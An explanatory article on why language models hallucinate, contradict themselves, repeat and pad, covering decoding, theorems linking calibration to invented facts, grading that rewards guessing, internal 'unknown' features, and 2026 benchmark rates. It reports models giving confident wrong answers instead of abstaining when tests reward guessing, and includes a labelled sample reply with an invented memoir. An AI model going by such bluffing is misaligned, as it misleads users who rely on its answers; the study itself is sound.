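# Hallucination, self-contradiction, repetition and verbosity in the writing of language models

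## What are these faults, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their prose is fluent but has some well-known faults. It can contain invented things presented as fact (hallucination), claims that conflict with each other (self-contradiction), repetition, or more words than the reader needs (verbosity). A model produces all of this text the same way, one small piece at a time.

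### One token at a time

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Tokenizers differ in how they divide text. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers who use its Claude models, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can cut the same text into up to about 35% more tokens than the older one did. Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare how long-winded two models are, unless the models share a tokenizer.

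Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token. That token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position, and the cycle runs until the model picks an end marker or hits a length limit. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

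$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding tokens, including those the model itself picked. The model can add text after a bad pick but cannot erase it.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations going and returns the one with the highest overall probability it has found. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It divides every logit $u$ by a number $t$ before the conversion into probabilities:

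$$p(\text{token } l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/t)}$$

Take the words "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, with made-up numbers, that only four tokens can follow.

| Next token | Probability at $t=1$ | Probability at $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 83% |
| Sydney | 25% | 14% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 2% |
| home | 5% | 1% |

Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which shifts probability from less likely options to the most likely one. Greedy decoding gives Canberra every time. Sampling gives the wrong city about one time in three at $t=1$ and about one time in six at $t=0.5$. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding.

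Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed under the name nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities. With $p=0.9$ and $t=1$, Canberra and Sydney total only 85%, so Melbourne is also kept and "home" is removed. At $t=0.5$ the two leading cities total 97%, so only they are kept. The related top-k rule keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Removing unlikely tokens matters because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and their tiny probabilities add up. But top-p sampling selects tokens by probability, not truth, so at $t=1$ it keeps Melbourne, which is a false answer, and removes "home", which could have begun a true sentence ("home to many public museums").

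Holtzman and colleagues showed how both extremes can fail by giving GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

Users of some newer commercial models can no longer adjust these settings, and the company chooses the decoding rule. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Anthropic's interface for programmers rejects any request that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Google ignores the same settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had earlier advised against temperatures below 1.0 because they might cause looping.

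### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model starts with random internal numbers called parameters. The training program runs through passages from the corpus, compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting model, called a base model, as an approximation to the distribution of text in the corpus. A base model continues documents, so if it is given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may just as plausibly produce more questions, as in an exam.

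Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers tune it on example conversations, on judgements by people or other models about which answers are better, and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and computer programs. The training of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, relies heavily on the checkable tasks. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training often aims to reduce hallucination. Post-training changes the probabilities the model computes, but the model still produces text the same way, with a decoding rule picking from those probabilities.

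Much of post-training depends on a second model, the reward model, because no company can pay people to grade every practice answer. Human judges compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many of these choices, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers judges tend to choose. The language model then writes practice answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the judges are biased toward some feature of style, the reward model's scores will be too.

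### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is plausible content that is false or that has no support in the source the user supplied. Plausibility separates it from an ordinary mistake. Kalai and colleagues include the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?" among their examples of errors, but it wouldn't give anyone a false belief. In May 2025, they also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong but plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation.

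Out-of-date answers are harder to classify. *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo instead of Paris. *HalluLens* classifies this as a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction is sensible for engineers, who would fix an outdated answer by supplying newer information and an invented one by training the model to abstain (admit that it does not know). It is less useful to readers, who cannot inspect the training data and are misled either way, so the outdated answer is a hallucination by the plain definition above.

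Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged error ("I'm not sure, but perhaps 1987") counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should count, because readers can take a hedge as a sign to check the claim. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different kinds of error.

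Hallucinations are usually divided into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't mention. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with news summaries. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the hallucination is extrinsic.

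In this older sense, an extrinsic hallucination can be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a summary that correctly supplied the year of a London mayoral election, which the article had not given. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions in that study, which tested systems from before the chatbot era, were wrong. Because chatbots often work with no source document, the meaning has shifted. Intrinsic now covers conflict with the prompt or source, and extrinsic covers conflict with the world. Kalai and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic hallucination in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the prompt contained the word, which has only one D.

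A source text sometimes disagrees with the facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Whether the reply is a hallucination depends on whether the task treats the passage or the world as the authority, and Liu and colleagues want every test of hallucination to specify this in advance.

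In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the word for language models because a model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing a false memory without intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people understand it. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that this term is more considerate towards people with mental illness, but grants that both words liken a machine to a human patient.

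"Confabulation" also has two nearly opposite technical meanings, even in two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for arbitrary wrong answers, which may change, perhaps to the right one, if you ask the identical question again. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that you can't correct by rewording the question or changing the decoding settings. "Hallucination" is the safer word, if only because its ambiguities are better known.

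### Contradiction, repetition and length

A self-contradiction consists of two statements by the same model, in one text or conversation, that cannot both be true. If a user writes that a meeting is on Tuesday and the reply puts it on Wednesday, that is an intrinsic hallucination, because the reply conflicts with the user's words. If the user never mentioned a day, and the reply gives Wednesday in its first line and Thursday in its last, the model has contradicted itself. The two faults are harder to separate in a long conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Ji and colleagues count the dialogue history as part of the source, and Bang and colleagues list conflict with a model's own previous output as a form of hallucination. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a reader who finds a self-contradiction knows that at least one of the statements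 is false without looking anything up. An open correction ("the date above is wrong, it should be Thursday") is not a self-contradiction, because it withdraws the earlier statement.

Repetition covers two faults that look very different in the text. One is the loop, a stretch of output in which the model repeats the same tokens or the same statement and fails to move on. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' samples, GPT-2 continued a news item about stranded whales by saying four times in two sentences, with small changes of wording, that the number had risen by more than 50 per cent. A song's refrain repeats more exactly than the whale passage, but it isn't a loop, because a new verse comes between the repetitions.

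An overused phrase is a word, phrase or name that a model uses across many texts far more often than human writers do. A single text can't show this, so someone has to count the phrase across many texts by both. For example, a phrase might appear once in one of every twenty essays by a model and once in one of every thousand by people, a fifty-fold difference.

Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Four hundred words on the dosage of a painkiller may be suitably thorough for a nurse but far too long for someone who asked how many tablets are safe in a day. A rough test is to delete a sentence and see whether that reader has lost anything. Anthropic tells developers in its guide that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than Claude Opus 4.8, and recommends asking for concision in the prompt. Whether the extra sentences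 are padding depends on what people were asking for.

### A marked example

Suppose a user mentions that the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened in 1890, and asks how long it took to build. "About eight years" would be a sufficient answer. The following reply, written as an illustration, has every fault described above, and a letter follows each one.

> The Forth Bridge stands as a testament to (a) Victorian engineering. It took eight years to build and opened in 1898 (b). Benjamin Baker, one of its designers, recalled the work in his memoir *Spanning the Firth* (1901) (c). Bridges allow people and goods to cross water, and the time needed to build one can depend on many factors (d). After twelve years of construction (e), the first trains crossed. The painters then painted the steel, and the painters painted the steel, and the painters painted the steel, and (f)

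Finer classifications exist, including one with ten categories of error, but six marks are enough here.

| Mark | Fault | What a reader needs in order to find it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Overused phrase | Counts from many texts by the model and by people |
| b | Intrinsic hallucination | The user's message |
| c | Extrinsic hallucination | A library catalogue or a web search |
| d | Verbosity | The question, and some idea of who asked it |
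| e | Self-contradiction (with "eight years") | Only the passage, though settling which figure is right takes an outside source |
| f | Loop | Only the passage |

The loop is easy to spot, and an attentive reader will notice the contradiction between eight years and twelve. Someone who reads the passage on a website, without the user's message, cannot compare 1898 with the prompt and must look the date up. The memoir is the hardest fault to catch because its title and date are believable, its named author really did help to design the bridge, and nothing in the passage shows that the book is invented. Even a search that finds no such book leaves some doubt, since catalogues have gaps.

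## Why do language models invent content?

Errors in the training text explain some inventions, because a model can reproduce a misconception that many people have written down, but they don't explain why a model would make up the title of a memoir that nobody wrote. Kalai and colleagues argue in a September 2025 preprint that a model would invent content even if its training corpus had no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revise the argument and add an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods unavoidable for a base model, and that developers then grade chatbots in a way that rewards guessing.

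### Writing text and judging it

The claim about pretraining is a theorem that links writing to a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. In this task, a classifier has to decide whether a plausible text is valid or contains an error. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked uniformly at random from a large set of plausible texts that contain errors.

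Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let $|E|$ be the number of possible errors. If the model gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model contains an error.
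- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model, used as a classifier, gets wrong.
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Add up the probabilities the model gives to all texts above the threshold, do the same with their probabilities in the training distribution, and $\delta$ is the difference between the totals.

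A small example illustrates the bound. Each statement gives a birthday for one of 1,000 people, whose birthdays come up equally often. If we ignore 29 February, 1,000 of the possible statements are true and 364,000 are false. The corpus gives the birthdays of 800 of these people but only the names of the other 200, and a birthday can't be inferred from a name.

A well-trained model gives each of the 800 true statements it has seen a probability of 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it can only spread 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, or 1/365,000 per statement. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all 200 true statements along with the false ones. Those 200 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.3%. The 800 statements above the threshold have a total probability of 80% in both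 the model and the training distribution, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 20% minus 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a random date is right once in 365 tries.

The general proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but has a probability above $1/|E|$ in the model's own writing, which is at least twice as much. A valid text that the classifier rejects has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ under the model, so all such texts together have at most $|V|/|E|$. But a calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as the training distribution does, so any of that probability not on valid texts is on errors.

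The proof assumes only that the model fits the distribution of its training text and that some facts can't be determined from that text. It doesn't depend on next-token prediction or on any particular kind of neural network.

### Facts that appear once

The example assumed that 200 birthdays were missing, but nobody can directly count what a corpus leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already addressed this problem with an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If you draw items at random, the chance that the next one is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

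Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then roughly 20% of further statements of this kind would concern people whose birthday the corpus lacks, and a base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. In the proof, even a model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once, makes these errors, because they concern birthdays it never saw. The proof uses the once-seen birthdays only to estimate how common the unseen ones are.

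"At least 20%" is also a slight simplification. For facts with no pattern behind them, the later theorem of Kalai and colleagues puts the floor, with a probability of at least 99%, at

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday), and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $\text{sr}=20\%$, $\delta=0$ and 100 million examples, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0%. With one million examples it drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and therefore uninformative. The theorem also shows that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the 20% figure is close to exact at that scale.

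The original version by Kalai and Vempala did not cover questions or answers of "I don't know". Its main example was posts reporting what a friend had for lunch, where and why. If half of such posts report something that no other post does, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between facts seen only once, calibration and hallucination.

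The argument sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. It also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or to a summary that contradicts its source, because, as Kalai and Vempala note, one could check the summary against the source and discard it.

The most awkward gap in this explanation is invented books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a real title tends to appear on many pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, because the model's parameters have to encode titles along with everything else. A plain database built from the same corpus would be more reliable. The imaginary Forth Bridge memoir is one of these inventions, so the count of once-seen facts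 doesn't explain it.

The general bound also covers errors that come from a badly suited model rather than from rare facts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from only the two before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction when one sentence should end in "her mind" and the other in "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a similar cause. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out in its working and reliably counts one D.

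### Calibration, and how a model can escape the bound

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small. This requires much less than calibration, which for a weather forecaster means that it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. The model's total probability for texts above one threshold only has to be close to the true total. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability meets this requirement.

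Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a small $\delta$ after pretraining. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, its predictions would improve if the probabilities of those texts were all multiplied by one common factor and the whole distribution were then rescaled to sum to one. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve its predictions, so a model flexible enough to make this change shouldn't end up with a large $\delta$. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

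A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The corpus rarely contains that reply, but the model always produces it, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful exception, a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The title of the 2024 paper sounds stronger than this, but the word "Calibrated" limits its claim to calibrated models.

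Adding more abstentions to the training corpus doesn't solve the problem by itself. A base model would learn to abstain about as often as the writers in the corpus do, and it would still guess where they would have given an answer it has never seen. To abstain more often than they do, the model has to stop imitating them. Post-training can teach it to do this, so we still need to explain why chatbots invent things.

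### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability $q$ of being right therefore earns $q$ points on average, while an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The same holds for a model that can search the web, because it must still either guess or abstain when the search finds nothing.

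Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest.

In one study of ten prominent benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a fair reply with some hallucinations can score higher (5 or 6) than a reply that doesn't help the user (3 or 4).

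The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points and to put the rule in the question itself. The number $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The preprint misprints it as 2, which would move the threshold to two-thirds.) A guess then earns on average

$$q-3(1-q)=4q-3$$

which is above zero only if $q$ is more than 0.75.

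| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

An abstention scores zero in both columns. Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The new element is telling the model the penalty before it answers. Otherwise, any penalty would favour either cautious models or bold ones, and developers could keep disagreeing about the right level.

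In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such rules would change which methods developers prefer. They scored four models on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated: without → with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without → with safeguard |
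|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models. With the penalty stated, the safeguard raised every score. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models scored below zero at both levels, so each would have done better by answering no questions. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so stating the penalty evidently didn't make them good at judging when they were about to make a mistake.

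These results show what accuracy scores reward, but not how much that reward contributes to hallucination in current chatbots, because Kalai and colleagues trained no models under different grading rules. They argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark scores, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so evaluations no longer all create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties also have a practical limit, since people who use chatbots rarely specify how sure they want the model to be.

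### Wrong answers from a model that has the facts

The birthday argument is about facts the model never learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that missing knowledge can't explain. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and the model has to name the other. A simplified version asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. A model may answer "Einstein" anyway, because texts often mention him and relativity together.

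Hu and colleagues also asked each model about the decisive facts separately. Across eight set-ups of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models, without web search, error rates on the main questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Depending on the set-up, between 36% and 80% of the errors came from models that had answered both of the separate questions correctly. At most 5.5% came from models that got both wrong. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no mistakes, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but had difficulty retrieving the right fact for the comparison.

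More reasoning helped some models a great deal. With a higher reasoning setting, the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. (Gemini had the lowest error rates overall, but it also helped to write the questions.)

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts: an association that is frequent in the training text outweighs the rarer one needed to answer the question. Their proof relies on the strong assumption that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, though they also have a version that allows it a limited influence. The simplest form of the idea, that models prefer famous names, failed their own test. If it were right, errors would be more common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, but the wrong scientist was more famous in 61%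 of all questions and in only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore suspect narrower associations, such as between a person and a particular award or institution, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish their training data.

Choosing the wrong one of two real scientists is quite different from inventing a memoir, and Hu and colleagues expressly exclude fabrication caused by missing knowledge. But their results suggest that models would still give false answers even if the training corpus contained every fact many times.

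### Signals of ignorance inside the model

Research has found internal traces in language models of whether they recognise a name. Without such traces, better incentives could achieve little, because a model would have no basis for declining to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to examine two small Gemma 2 models from Google. This tool breaks down the long list of numbers that a model computes at each token into a few active features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise.

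Researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the models' middle layers.

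Ferrando and colleagues changed the strength of these features to test whether they affect what the model writes. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, and could also make it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature from the model's parameters, the model refused far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature affected the number of refusals less, but in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

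One known part of the mechanism involves components of the network called attention heads, some of which move facts from the position of a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature makes these heads take less information from the name.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This fits the division that Kalai and colleagues describe, since pretraining yields information about what the model knows, and later training affects whether the model acts on it. The evidence is limited because the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and because the changes added to the internal state were about twice its size.

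Anthropic found something similar when it traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes circuits, or groups of connected features, that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. The "I don't know" circuit is active by default, and features for known names switch it off. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the company's post on the same research, suggests that many hallucinations happen when these features switch it off by mistake. If that is right, a half-familiar name should be more likely to lead to a hallucination than a completely unfamiliar one, because the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question.

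Two forum posts add smaller pieces of evidence. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes copying the model's features for Michael Jordan, at double strength, onto an invented man called Michael Batkin. This raised the probability of "basketball" as the next word from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. *Abstention Geometry* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. Such a model can represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it.

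None of this reliably detects wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another small chat model, Gemma 2B, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Comparing its activity before one right and one wrong answer identified the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues tried three detectors that read the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, and these scored only 57% to 66% on the same measure. Three detectors based on the model's uncertainty did worse, at 53% to 58%, because the model was often confident in its wrong answers. A checker that could compare the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 99%.

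### How one false statement leads to another

In a longer text, a model also conditions on its own earlier output, including the false parts. Suppose a model has sampled "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" and continued with "which became the national capital in". Any year that follows will be false. Only a retraction would be truthful, and Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to produce one if its training documents don't break off to admit ignorance. Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and others named this effect "snowballing" in a 2023 paper, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes that other researchers have proposed.

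Writing one token at a time does not, in principle, force a language model to invent content. Kalai and Vempala point out that any distribution over whole documents can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. A perfect model of true documents would therefore give no probability to a token that would make the document false. Kalai and colleagues add that people also produce one word at a time. But the mathematical argument ignores limits on computation. A real network has a fixed amount of processing in which to pick each token, and it may not be enough to foresee that a promising phrase has no truthful ending. Kalai and Vempala accept that this limit may matter for transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots.

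This suggests that the order in which a model writes things should matter. If DeepSeek-V3 is asked for only the number of Ds, it has to give a number immediately. DeepSeek-R1 goes through the letters first, so the correct count is already in the text when it gives its answer. A reasoning model can also correct a mistake in its reasoning before it starts the answer, but any mistake it doesn't correct will affect the later steps in the same way as any other false statement.

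Snowballing would also change how falsehoods are distributed. If biographies contain 20 claims each, and each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, 46% of the biographies contain at least one falsehood. If one falsehood makes others more likely while the overall rate stays at 3%, the falsehoods are concentrated in fewer biographies. A reader who finds a wrong date would then have reason to be especially suspicious of the sentences that build on it.

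## How often do current models invent content?

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 2%, Fortune (2026) reported. In September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51%. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because a hallucination rate depends on the task and on the numerator and denominator the tester chooses.

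### What AA-Omniscience measures

The 51% comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, models answer each question once, in their own words and without web search or other tools. A reply can be correct, incorrect, partial or an abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

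$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

Two hypothetical models each receive 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 30 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on 63.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
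|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 30/50 = 60% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 7% |
| Wrong ÷ answers given | 30/80 = 38% | 7/37 = 19% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 20 | 23 |

Most of Model A's answers are true, although someone who reads that it "hallucinates 60% of the time" will probably think that most are false. Model B's 10% makes it sound more reliable than it is, because nearly one in five of the answers it gives is wrong and it leaves almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, on which the two models are almost level.

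The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns the answers to 10 of the 20 questions it used to decline. It now gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, so its hallucination rate rises from 60% to 75% although it makes no new mistakes. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate (1%) was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers.

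### Results from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis published the newest rates on 17 November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The figures for Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published three weeks earlier. All these results are for v1.1. The words in brackets in the table are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

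| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | about 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | probably above 68% | 59% | probably under 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. For example, Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of the 32% it didn't get right. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's accuracy was higher than the older Fable 5.1's 68%, and 59% of the questions Astra didn't get right is therefore less than 19% of the total.

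The models that answer the most questions correctly also guess the most. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% corresponds to wrong answers on fewer than one in five questions. Gemini 4 Argon gives far fewer wrong answers but leaves about half of the questions unanswered. The better choice depends on whether the user can check the answers. A lawyer with a case database open might accept some wrong answers to get more correct ones. Someone asking about a drug dose at home would be better off with a model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

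Chance explains little of the gap between the companies. With 3,000 questions and a single run, chance could plausibly shift Carbon's rate by about two percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by about three. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is small enough that it may be due to chance alone.

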